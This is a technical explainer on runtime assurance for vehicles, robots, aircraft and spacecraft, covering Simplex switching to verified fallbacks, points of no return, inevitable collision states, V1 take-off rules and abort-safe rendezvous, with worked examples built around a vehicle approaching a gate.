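Hysteresis reduces chattering by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for avoiding an alarm. Suppose the fallback returns control only if the vehicle could accelerate for 3 seconds and still stop. From rest this takes 9 m, so the vehicle would stay where it was. Hobbs and colleagues also mention gradually blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary of the safe region.

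A designer can also reduce switching by making the alarm slower to trip, but that is dangerous. One comparison monitor in *AutoAgent0* intervened only after three consecutive warnings. In one drive, the warning did not last that long and the car hit a pedestrian. It is safer to add the extra requirement for leaving the fallback than for entering it.

A latched fallback that keeps control for too long can interfere with the task or create a new danger. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course and has to end it as soon as the ground is no longer a threat, though the pilot can interrupt it at any time. Giving control back is a hand-over, so the state at release must lie in the initiation set of whichever option takes over, or be one from which a resumed option can continue.

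### Two driving systems

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* builds the monitor into the options. On a simulated three-lane highway, its virtual driver has options for keeping its speed, changing it in steps of 2 m/s, changing lanes and braking in an emergency. At every time step, the software constructs a hypothetical state in which the car has reached the manoeuvre's target speed and position and everything else is unchanged. It tests whether cars could still brake in time to avoid a collision in that state and in states between the current one and the target. If the test fails, the software adds the current state to the option's termination set, the states in which the option always ends, and removes it from the initiation set, the states in which the option can start. A lane change that becomes unsafe halfway therefore ends, and the driver cannot select it again until the test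 passes.

The emergency option brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and holds the car's sideways position. It ends after every time step, so it never latches. Its initiation set contains every state, which formally satisfies the hand-over condition, but braking cannot prevent a crash from some of those states. Protection therefore depends on the braking test, which is meant to keep the car out of such states and relies on assumptions about how hard other cars can brake.

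An aborted lane change can also leave the car between two lanes, where the emergency option will keep it. The lane-change options can bring it to the nearest lane centre on either side, but only at 3 m/s or more, so a car that has braked below that speed has to accelerate first. In a version that runs separate options for speed and steering, ending the lane change does not end the speed option, so a designer has to check that the speed option is still safe without the lane change.

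No trained policy crashed in the paper's own simulator during training or evaluation. The comparison policy, which had no options but obeyed the same braking limits, did not crash either, so the result supports the braking test more than the use of termination sets.

*AutoAgent0* keeps the driving policy separate and checks each trajectory the policy proposes. A verifier scores the trajectory on collisions, drivable road, time to collision, progress and lane keeping, and accepts it if the score is at least 0.43. A "verified" trajectory has passed these checks, which is much weaker than a formal proof of safety. If no proposal passes, the vision-language model chooses among fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle. The software turns the choice into trajectories, and the same verifier checks them.

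While the car carries out an admitted manoeuvre, a lighter set of checks can interrupt it and trigger braking or a new plan. The fallback is therefore a monitored option with its own fallback. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes as a last resort. This braking does not have to meet the verifier's threshold, and the paper states that it lacks the assurance of a verified manoeuvre.

The exception is practical because a car that needed a passing score to brake might have no command left to follow. But the system then applies its least checked action after everything else has failed. Nothing establishes that the car can still stop in time, or that the place where it stops is an abort state.

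In tests, braking nevertheless prevented many collisions. On Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards, the driving policy SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.4% of routes and had 0.445 collisions per route. With the verifier, improved perception and braking as the only fallback, it succeeded on 74.0% and had 0.050 collisions per route. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4% but also raised collisions to 0.145 per route. The manoeuvres reduced how often the system needed to recover, from 54.2 to 20.3 times per kilometre, which suggests that braking often left the car facing the same problem.

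These results leave out the time the vision-language model takes to choose a manoeuvre, because the simulator pauses while it does so. The choice typically took 4.18 seconds in the main tests, during which a real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover about 42 m. The paper acknowledges that its results do not show protection during such a delay and calls for independent low-level safety control. On a real road, a simpler fallback would have to take over while the model was still choosing a better manoeuvre.

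## Simplex switching to a verified fallback

In *AutoAgent0*, last-resort braking has the least evidence behind it of any action, whereas the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s, has the strongest evidence for its last resort. An advanced but unverified controller runs the system as long as a simple, verified fallback could still rescue it. A monitor, called the decision module, checks at regular intervals whether rescue is still possible and switches to the fallback before it becomes impossible.

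### Why the advanced controller needs no proof

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, so that it can only rearrange them. A simple check then goes through the output once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the rearranging instead.

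A command to a physical system is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. The decision module therefore checks the state that the command leads to, and accepts even a poor command if the fallback could recover from that state.

Engineers must then prove that the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in its recoverable set, and that the decision module switches before the system leaves that set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these proofs don't get harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat them when they change that controller. They add that the arrangement should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller itself.

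Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The 747 had been in service for over 25 years, which is strong evidence that its control laws are reliable but not a mathematical proof, so the 777 follows the Simplex pattern without fully meeting its standard of verification.

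### The switching rule and its proof

Let R be the fallback's recoverable set and T the decision period. At each check, the monitor applies this rule:

The advanced controller may continue only if every state the system could reach under any command before the next check lies in R. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The proof that the system stays safe uses induction on the checks. Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the advanced controller continues, the rule ensures that the system stays in R until the next check. If the fallback takes over, the system also stays in R, because the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely from the current state, and therefore from every state it passes through on the way. In both cases the system is in R at the next check, where the same argument applies. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and every state in R meets the safety requirements.

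This proof requires nothing of the advanced controller except that its commands respect the system's physical limits. The controller can be a neural network, a person or a planner that interrupts an option whenever another has a higher expected reward. Such a planner can switch options any number of times between checks, because the rule already covers every command it could give.

The proof holds only if the system starts in R, the fallback works from every state in R, and the monitor's prediction includes every state the system could reach. If the prediction also includes states the system couldn't reach, the monitor may switch too early, but the system stays safe.

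### The rule at the gate

For as long as the gate might shut, the rule treats it as a wall. Let v be the vehicle's speed and D its distance to the gate. The worst command is full acceleration, because it produces both the highest speed and the shortest remaining distance. After T seconds of it, the speed is v + T and the distance is D − vT − T²/2. The vehicle can still stop if

(v + T)²/2 ≤ D − vT − T²/2,

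which simplifies to

v² + 4vT + 2T² ≤ 2D.

When T = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition for a recoverable state, v² ≤ 2D. The other terms are the extra margin needed because checks happen only at intervals.

The option accelerates fully from rest, so after t seconds v = t and D = 18 − t²/2. Putting these into the rule gives (t + T)² ≤ 18, or t ≤ 4.24 − T. The point of no return is therefore 4.24 seconds after the start, when the vehicle is halfway to the gate. If the monitor checks every half second, it can safely let the vehicle continue until 3.74 seconds, when the vehicle is about 7 m from the start and 11 m from the gate. A vehicle that passes a check at that moment accelerates for another half second, reaching 4.24 m/s with 9 m left, and needs all 9 m to stop.

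A delay in switching has the same effect as a longer decision period. In the earlier example with one-second checks and a half-second delay, the monitor tripped at 4 seconds and the vehicle hit the gate. Under the rule, T becomes 1.5 seconds and the vehicle may not continue after 2.74 seconds, so it fails the check at 3 seconds and stops almost 6 m before the gate.

Under this rule, a vehicle drives through a gate only if the gate is guaranteed to stay open, for example by a lock that engages while the vehicle can still stop.

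The monitor can be less strict if it receives each command in advance and checks only that command, as in the version Sha describes. At 4 m/s and 10 m from the gate, the vehicle fails the check that covers every possible command over the next half second. But if the advanced controller's next command is to coast, the vehicle will still be moving at 4 m/s when it is 8 m from the gate, which is just enough room to stop.

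### A pilot as the advanced controller

The F-16's Auto GCAS divides the work the same way, with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The jets have carried it since autumn 2014. In the May 2016 rescue, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, the student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then gave the command to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover.

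All these warnings depended on a pilot who could respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not detect that the pilot was unconscious, so the same design works for an inattentive pilot or a faulty autopilot. The jet lost more than 900 feet per second on average during the dive, so even one second between checks would have used up a large part of the remaining height. A single rescue shows that the arrangement can work in service, but not how often it fails to act or acts unnecessarily.

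### Returning control

In the original Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way for it to regain control automatically. Control can return safely whenever the switching rule would let the advanced controller continue from the current state, because the induction proof then covers the return like any other check. The paper uses stricter conditions to prevent chattering. One is to simulate the advanced controller for a number of steps and return control only if it would pass every check. Another is to wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary.

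They used the latter for a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns to a clear heading and drives until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. At full speed, the advanced controller can stay in control with an obstacle as close as 0.41 m.

An advanced controller that regains control may repeat the mistake that triggered the switch. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, this controller is a neural network, and the system retrains it while the fallback is in control. At each step, a simulator predicts the state that the network's command would have produced, and the network receives a large penalty if the fallback could not have recovered from that state. Safety does not depend on the success of this retraining, because the monitor still checks every command.

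The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the retrained network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. In a simulated artificial pancreas, whose fallback switches off the insulin pump, retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from all 1,000 to none. The researchers had deliberately under-trained that network, so the rover results are a better guide to the likely benefit.

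They also found that a fallback can hide a controller's mistakes during training. When the fallback replaced each dangerous command and the network learned only from the replacement, its training never included the results of its own dangerous commands. On a pendulum-balancing task, networks trained this way proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands proposed none.

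### A machine-checked proof

A proof on paper can contain gaps. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, therefore formalised the Simplex argument in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved once, for all systems of this type, that the system stays safe if its designer can establish three facts:

- The system starts in a safe state, and either the advanced controller may continue from there or the fallback can take over.
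- Whatever the advanced controller does between checks, the system stays safe and ends in a state where one of these is still true.
- The fallback keeps the system safe from every state in which it can take over.

These correspond to the steps of the induction proof. The advanced controller appears only as a black box with limits on its output.

Their worked example is almost the same as the gate. A vehicle accelerates from rest towards a wall, at an unknown rate up to a fixed limit. With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², 18 m of room and half-second checks, under their condition the vehicle must brake 7 m from the start, which agrees with the calculation above. (The printed formula for this position is correct only when the acceleration limit is 1, because it subtracts a time from a speed.) But the condition sets a fixed position, so a vehicle moving at 1 m/s would also have to brake there,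 although it needs only half a metre to stop. Slagel and colleagues report that while working on the proof they discovered the required limit on the time between checks, which is 4.24 seconds for these numbers.

A follow-up, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds the return of control. The designer must also prove that whenever the condition for returning control holds, the advanced controller is allowed to continue. One of its three examples concerns a drone that sidesteps an oncoming aircraft while flying on. To keep a separation of r metres, it must start the sidestep before the gap between them shrinks to

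r + 2V(T + √(2r/A)),

where V is the maximum speed of each aircraft and A the drone's sideways acceleration. The square root is the time it takes to move r metres sideways. For a separation of 10 m, speeds of 10 m/s and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the gap must be 70 m with one check per second but only 52 m with ten.

Slagel and colleagues also give a rule for proving that the system can return to a state where the advanced controller may continue. A proof using this rule shows that at least one possible run returns to such a state, not that every run does.

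### When the recoverable set is too small

The recoverable set that engineers compute is usually smaller than the true one, because the software encloses all possible futures of the system in simple shapes such as boxes, and the excess space accumulates over time. The proof still holds if the fallback keeps the system inside the smaller set, but the monitor switches more often than necessary. Suppose engineers can certify the gate vehicle's braking only where v² ≤ D, although it works wherever v² ≤ 2D. With half-second checks, the last moment at which the vehicle may continue moves from 3.74 to 2.96 seconds. The fallback therefore takes control 2.6 m earlier, while the vehicle is in no danger.

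Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, enlarge the known set while the system runs. When a proposed command would take the system outside this set, their software calculates how the fallback would behave from a small box of states around the predicted one. If the fallback would return the system to the known set without breaking a requirement, the software adds these states to the set and the advanced controller continues. They call this a proof on demand, and the system can reuse it whenever it returns to the same states. If the proof fails, the software can look for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known set and add it to the fallback as a patch.

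The method also covers requirements with deadlines. In a test with two connected water tanks, the level in one tank was allowed to fall below 0.12 m only if it rose to 0.3 m within 30 time units. A low level is therefore recoverable early in that period but may not be recoverable near the end. Maderbacher and colleagues include the elapsed time in the state, so a missed deadline becomes an unsafe state and the usual switching rule applies. When the advanced controller kept the inflow shut, the fallback opened it at the last moment that still allowed the tank to fill in time.

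They also simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap required many proofs, but the number later settled at about 40 per lap. Using a larger box for each proof reduced the number of proofs but made each one harder. Over 15,000 control cycles, boxes four times as wide cut successful extensions from 2,945 to 803 and raised fallback interventions from 123 to 268.

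An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof on demand took less than a second. A system that cannot wait that long has to switch to the fallback and complete the proof later. Searching for patches was much slower. Ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing the search in simulation before deployment. Their car could change speed instantly and so had no stopping distance. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would handle the main difficulty in the gate example.

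Providing several fallbacks can also enlarge the set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses two for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The advanced controller may continue if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot can change to the faster fallback once it enters that fallback's recoverable set, but it can't change back, which prevents endless switching. Control returns to the advanced controller when the robot is close enough to its path and heading in nearly the right direction.

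The recoverable sets also depend on the curvature of the path. Jäger and colleagues compute a separate set for each range of curvatures in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the software finds the curvatures it could meet during a recovery and counts a state as recoverable only if it belongs to all the corresponding sets. On a straight stretch, the monitor therefore doesn't have to allow for sharp bends. Each decision took the monitor 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

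They tested the design in 1,000 simulated runs per configuration, each with a three-second fault that reversed the steering. The robot always stayed within 1 m of its path. When the monitor switched, the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one or the other. Adding the second fallback therefore let the advanced controller move only slightly farther from the path before the switch.

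### Wrong models and shared faults

In those simulations, the robot moved exactly as the monitor's model predicted, but the physical robot did not, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting one control step ahead had been enough in simulation, but it led to deviations of up to 11 m on the physical robot.

Jäger and colleagues responded by checking whether the fallback could still recover if the current command continued for longer. When they predicted 10 steps, or half a second, ahead, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 m of its path. With both fallbacks, the robot exceeded the limit three times, when it switched directly to the faster one. This suggests that an extra fallback can reduce safety when the model is wrong, because choosing which one to use depends on the same model. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept the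 robot within the limit in every configuration.

They then used a 12-step margin to supervise a neural network on an outdoor track. The network needed about one brief intervention per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. But there were only three runs, and the original proof's guarantee does not cover a margin chosen from tests.

A small error in the model can be enough to cause a collision. Suppose the gate vehicle's brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. A vehicle that starts braking at 4.24 m/s with 9 m left now needs 11.25 m to stop and hits the gate at 1.9 m/s. If the designer had assumed the weaker brakes from the start, the last moment to continue would have been about a quarter of a second earlier, at 3.5 seconds instead of 3.74. But a designer can make this allowance only by knowing how weak the brakes might become.

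The fallback can also share a fault with the controller it replaces. For the guarantee to be valid, Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault on a stated list. Running the fallback on its own chip protects it from a crash of the main operating system, but not from a faulty sensor that both controllers use. Phan and colleagues, for example, assume that both controllers know the full state of the system.

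Suppose the gate vehicle's distance sensor reads 3 m too far. The monitor then lets the vehicle continue too long, and the fallback may start braking at 4.58 m/s with only 7.5 m left. The vehicle hits the gate at about 2.4 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed. A separate sensor for the monitor would help if it does not fail in the same way. The designer can also subtract 3 m from every reading. With an accurate sensor, the monitor then last lets the vehicle continue at 3.37 seconds. This works only if the error never exceeds 3 m.

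## Checking that every intermediate state has a safe recovery

A Simplex monitor keeps the gate vehicle safe, but it stops the vehicle on every approach, even when the gate stays open, because full acceleration always leads out of the recoverable set. A designer can discover this before the vehicle moves by checking every state the option could pass through. If some of those states have no safe recovery, the designer has to change the option or the fallback, or prove that the vehicle can safely complete the option from those states.

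### The condition

An option is abortable throughout if the fallback can rescue the system wherever the monitor might trip. Let Reach(o) contain every state that option o can visit from any start in its initiation set, including the state where it ends, under every disturbance within a stated bound. Let R be the fallback's recoverable set. The hand-over condition, in which Φ is the state that results when command u stays in force for a delay δ, then has to hold from all of these states, with w as the disturbance during the delay:

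Φ(x, u, w, δ) ∈ R for every x in Reach(o), every u that could be in force at x, and every w within the bound.

The delay itself must be safe too, and δ has to include the decision period if danger can arise between two checks.

The Simplex rule covers every command an untrusted controller could give, while this condition covers only those the option's own policy can give. More options therefore pass, but the result holds only if the software runs that policy as designed. If the policy is a neural network whose outputs nobody can predict, Reach(o) has to include the effects of every admissible command, and few useful options would pass.

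If options A and B are both abortable throughout, and A always ends in a state where B may start, then running A followed by B is also abortable throughout. Every state in the combined run belongs either to a run of A or to a run of B from a permitted start, so the fallback works in all of them. The same argument covers any number of options in any order, including loops. It also covers an agent that switches from A to B partway through to gain reward, as long as B's initiation set includes the state where it switches.

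The argument can fail if an alarm comes just before A ends, because B's first command may be in force when the fallback takes over. The simplest solution is to forbid a new option from starting while an alarm is pending. For the argument to hold, the state must also include any resource that gets used up. If A and B each use 60% of a battery, both may pass the check from a full charge, but B will start with only 40% if it runs after A.

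### What endpoint checks miss

The gate option starts with the vehicle at rest, which is an abort state. It ends with the vehicle moving through an open gate at 6 m/s, which violates no safety requirement. A planner that checks only these two states would accept the option.

In between, the vehicle needs as much room to stop as it has used to speed up, so it passes its point of no return halfway, after 9 m and 4.24 seconds. It covers the other 9 m in 1.76 seconds, and if the gate shuts at any point in that time, braking can't prevent a collision.

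Checking only a few intermediate states may miss the ones from which an abort would fail. If the planner checks the vehicle every two seconds, the vehicle is at rest at the first check, moving at 2 m/s with 16 m left at the second, moving at 4 m/s with 10 m left at the third, and in the open gateway at the fourth. It could stop in time from each of the first three states and is through the gate in the last, so the checks miss the entire stretch in which an abort would fail. Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2022) discuss this problem in *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptic Orbits*. Their method guarantees safety only at sampled moments, so they advise designers to use short time steps or to enlarge the region the spacecraft must avoid.

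The point of no return also depends on the brakes and on disturbances. If the vehicle accelerates at a and brakes at b, it can still stop in time if it starts braking within the first b/(a + b) of the distance. If it brakes at 0.5 m/s², the point of no return is a third of the way, at 6 m. Suppose instead that a slope can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, the vehicle speeds up at 1.1 m/s² and brakes at 0.9 m/s², and the point of no return moves from 9 m to 8.1 m.

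### Inevitable collision states

Robotics researchers have studied the opposite set, the states from which no abort can succeed. *Approximating State-Space Obstacles for Non-Holonomic Motion Planning*, a technical report, attributes the term "region of inevitable collision" to LaValle and Kuffner. *Inevitable collision states* formalized the idea as a state from which the system eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the system and the obstacles move.

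LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), a section of an online textbook, illustrates the region with a point that has the same acceleration limits and stopping distance (v²/2) as the gate vehicle. A less obvious example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of narrow corridors. If it cannot avoid hitting a wall inside, every state in the cave belongs to the region, and so does every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering.

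If avoiding collisions is the only safety requirement, the viability kernel consists of exactly the states that are not inevitable collision states. Staying out of inevitable collision states is necessary for a safe abort but not sufficient, because the installed fallback may brake too gently to avoid a collision.

Moving obstacles enlarge the region. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers an object that approaches a robot at speed v_b. With braking limit a, the robot needs a distance of

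(v + v_b)²/2a

to avoid being hit, because it has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object approaches. Suppose that another vehicle comes through the gate at 2 m/s just as ours sets off. Our vehicle then passes its point of no return after 2.47 seconds instead of 4.24. Standing still is no longer an abort state either, since the other vehicle would run into it.

Fraichard proposes that a robot should consider its own dynamics, the future movement of surrounding objects, and an unlimited time horizon. In a static environment, the robot only needs to look ahead for as long as it takes to stop. With moving objects, a collision may already be unavoidable but lie beyond any fixed horizon. He showed that three widely used collision avoidance methods, found in museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair, each fail at least one of these criteria. The robots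 had nevertheless operated in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that people had been avoiding the robots. If he is right, a clean record among alert pedestrians is weak evidence that the robot could have stopped by itself.

Applying the strict test everywhere can make a robot useless. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* observes that a robot among many people would have to stop and wait too often. It instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state and lets the robot proceed if that probability is low enough. Another compromise allows collisions but requires the robot to be at rest when one happens. Even *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which seeks stronger guarantees, achieves unlimited safety in moving surroundings only in two special cases.

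### Committing to finish

A vehicle driving toward a gate at any speed eventually gets too close to stop in front of it. The designer can therefore require only that the option be abortable up to a commitment point and safe to complete from there on. After that point, finishing the option is in effect the fallback, so the proof that completion is safe has to cover the same events that would have triggered an abort earlier.

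Suppose the gate takes time to swing shut and blocks the way only when fully closed. If it starts to shut t seconds into the approach, braking works when t is at most 4.24. Continuing works when the vehicle's remaining travel time to the gate, 6 − t seconds, is no longer than the time the gate takes to close. If the gate takes 3 seconds to close, continuing works from t = 3 onwards, so the designer can put the commitment point anywhere between 3 and 4.24 seconds. If the gate takes 1 second, continuing works only from t = 5, so the vehicle will crash whether it brakes or not if the gate starts to shut between 4.24 and 5 seconds into the approach.

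The shortest closing time that leaves no such gap is 1.76 seconds, or 2.26 seconds if braking starts half a second after the alarm.

Aviation regulators impose the same double requirement on take-offs. As a large aeroplane accelerates, it eventually becomes too fast to stop on the remaining runway. From then on, it has to be able to take off even if an engine fails. The speed that separates these two parts of the take-off is V1, which US regulations define in two ways in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*. V1 is the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, for the aeroplane to stop within the accelerate-stop distance. It is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue after losing the critical engine and still reach the required height within the take-off distance. If the runway is too short for one speed to satisfy both definitions,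 the aeroplane has to be lighter or use another runway.

Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed". *Mentor Matters*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes this as "subtly, but critically, incorrect", because at V1 a pilot who intends to stop must already be taking the first action to do so. The Flight Safety Foundation found the phrase in recent publications by the US Federal Aviation Administration and by accident investigators in several countries.

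The regulations explicitly allow for the pilot's reaction time. The manufacturer chooses a speed, V_EF, at which the critical engine is assumed to fail. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires V1 to be at least V_EF plus the speed gained before the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. If the aeroplane gains 2 m/s every second and the pilot takes one second to recognise the failure and react, V1 must be at least 2 m/s above V_EF. In options terms, the pilot is the monitor and the extra speed is the effect of the monitor's delay.

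The rules for calculating stopping distance are deliberately pessimistic. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerate-stop distance* (2012) adds the distance covered in 2 seconds at V1, which is about 150 m at 75 m/s. The manufacturer cannot count reverse thrust on a dry runway. It must also flight-test the most demanding stop with no more than 10% of the allowed wear left on each brake.

The committed part of the take-off needs its own evidence. eCFR's *Takeoff path* requires the manufacturer to establish the path with the critical engine inoperative from V_EF. The aeroplane must climb at every point after leaving the ground. From 400 feet, a twin-engine aeroplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Below 400 feet, the demonstration may not rely on any thrust change that requires pilot action. If the manufacturer assembles the path from separate segments, it must check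 the result against continuous take-offs.

This evidence covers the loss of one engine. A twin-engine aeroplane that loses both after V1 may be unable to stop or climb, so committing to the takeoff is safe only against the failures that the regulators included.

### Aborting a spacecraft rendezvous

A spacecraft approaching a space station can become committed in stages. Drifting can be a safe fallback far from the station, because an unpowered spacecraft may pass the station at a distance, but a spacecraft close to the station may need thrust to get away.

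In *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous in case of Partial Thrust Failure*, Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss (2020) require that whenever thrusters fail, some sequence of commands for the remaining ones keeps the spacecraft out of a forbidden region for a set number of steps. Aguilar Marsillach and colleagues (2022) plan a full approach to the International Space Station on this basis, starting 5 km away. At first, the spacecraft must be able to lose all thrust at any moment without drifting into an ellipsoid that extends kilometres around the station. When it gets near the ellipsoid, the same rule applies to a much smaller sphere. In the third phase, it may use its remaining thrusters to escape, and the planner covers 255 combinations of failures among its eight thrusters.

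Aguilar Marsillach and colleagues give this order a mathematical basis by proving that adding available thrust never enlarges the set of states from which an abort fails. Drifting, which uses no thrust, is therefore the most demanding fallback to plan for. If the gate vehicle's brakes failed completely and it could only drift, it would hit a closed gate from any forward speed, so its point of no return would be the moment it started to move.

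The planner removes the abort constraints for the final approach, because they would keep the spacecraft too far from the station to dock. This is a commitment point, but unlike the take-off rules, the method does not prove that the spacecraft can finish safely once it passes that point. A mission would need separate evidence that docking succeeds, or at least does no damage, when a thruster fails in the last few metres.

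Keeping an abort available takes extra fuel. In one simulated approach, the manoeuvres added up to a speed change of 13.4 m/s without the abort constraints and 20.6 m/s with them, an increase of 54%. The constraints guaranteed that the spacecraft would drift clear for three orbits, or a little over five hours. In tests of partial failures, the guarantee covered only a quarter of an orbit, so someone would have to arrange a longer-term plan within about half an hour.

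These guarantees assumed that only the Earth's idealised gravity acted on the spacecraft. When Aguilar Marsillach and colleagues added the Earth's flattened shape and the pull of the Sun and Moon to the simulation, 3 of 55 drifting spacecraft entered the ellipsoid. They crossed near its edge, still kilometres from the target. Enlarging the unsafe sets by a factor of 1.1 prevented all three violations. However, the researchers found this factor by simulation and tested it on the same 55 cases, so it might not be enough in others.

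A failure can also make the fallback less accurate. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) models a spacecraft that loses its main thrusters and has to escape with the small ones it normally uses for turning. Its thrust becomes weaker and less predictable, and its measurements may become noisier. A disturbance bound measured during normal flight would therefore be too small for the abort. When errors are random, the guarantee may have to be probabilistic. *Abort-safe spacecraft rendezvous under stochastic actuation and navigation uncertainty* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2022) presents a method that ensures a safe recovery only with high likelihood.

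When the close approach begins, *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) sets a maximum number of failures to plan for. It then favours routes that would remain safe after additional failures, where such routes exist.

### Fuel, time and the rest of the mission

A fallback that works now may stop working as fuel runs down, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a drone flies away from its base at 10 m/s with a battery that lasts 20 minutes, and its only fallback is to fly home. In still air, it passes its point of no return after 10 minutes, 6 km from base. With a tailwind of 2 m/s on the way out, it covers the ground at 12 m/s but can return at only 8 m/s, so it has to turn back within 8 minutes. If there is a second landing site 10 km from base, straight ahead, the drone has enough battery to reach at least one of the two sites from any point between them.

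A safe abort can also make the task impossible to complete. For example, a car that skips a required checkpoint may be able to stop safely at every moment but unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead before the car carries out a high-level command. The monitor rejects the command if a predicted state would be unsafe or would make the mission impossible because the car misses a checkpoint, enters a restricted region or uses up its budget. If the command is rejected, the car follows its lane and slows down.

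They tested the monitor in a highway simulator, deliberately giving the car faulty commands in 108 runs per method. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs without a monitor and in 73% with theirs. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car also completed 44% of its missions. That monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or budgets, although the designer could have included the restricted regions in its constraint set.

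A monitor that applied the mission rules only to the current state detected mission faults in 41% of runs, yet the success rate stayed at 44%. This suggests that many of its alarms came after the mission had passed its point of no return. With the full monitor, the success rate rose from 52% when it predicted one step ahead to 72% at four steps, and hardly changed with longer predictions.

Prediction did not ensure recovery. In all 30 runs that failed with the new monitor, the fallback activated but was insufficient, and 24 of those runs involved a driving safety failure. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs a stronger fallback. Their results also point to a gap in the monitor's test, which checks whether the proposed command keeps the car in acceptable states but not whether slowing down would still rescue the car and the mission from those states. If the fallback is supposed to protect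 the mission's progress and budget, the recoverable set has to account for them.

### What to do when the check fails

Restricting the initiation set is the simplest change, because the policy stays the same. An option that accelerates for 3 seconds from rest covers 4.5 m and then needs another 4.5 m to stop. It can therefore be aborted safely at any point if it starts only when the gate is at least 9 m away. The planner then needs another way to move the vehicle when it is closer. This change doesn't work for the original option. Full acceleration from rest passes its point of no return halfway to the gate, whatever the starting distance, so the restriction would leave no useful starts.

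A slower policy costs time. If the vehicle accelerates for 9 m and then brakes fully, it can stop before the gate from every state along the way, but it takes 8.5 seconds instead of 6 and ends at rest in front of the gate. To get through without stopping, it could brake only until it is moving at 1 m/s with half a metre left, and then coast. This takes 8 seconds and commits the vehicle for just the last half second. A gate that takes half a second to close can then no longer trap it, compared with the 1.76 seconds needed at full acceleration. (These times allow for no delay in braking.)

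Better brakes allow the vehicle to keep its fast approach. With emergency brakes that decelerate at 2 m/s², the point of no return moves to 12 m and the committed part shrinks to 1.1 seconds. The designer has to pay for the brakes, verify them, and make sure that hard braking doesn't injure passengers or destabilise a load. A different fallback, such as a turn-off just before the gate, could remove the commitment altogether if the vehicle can take the turn at every speed it might have reached, but it would add a decision that the monitor could get wrong.

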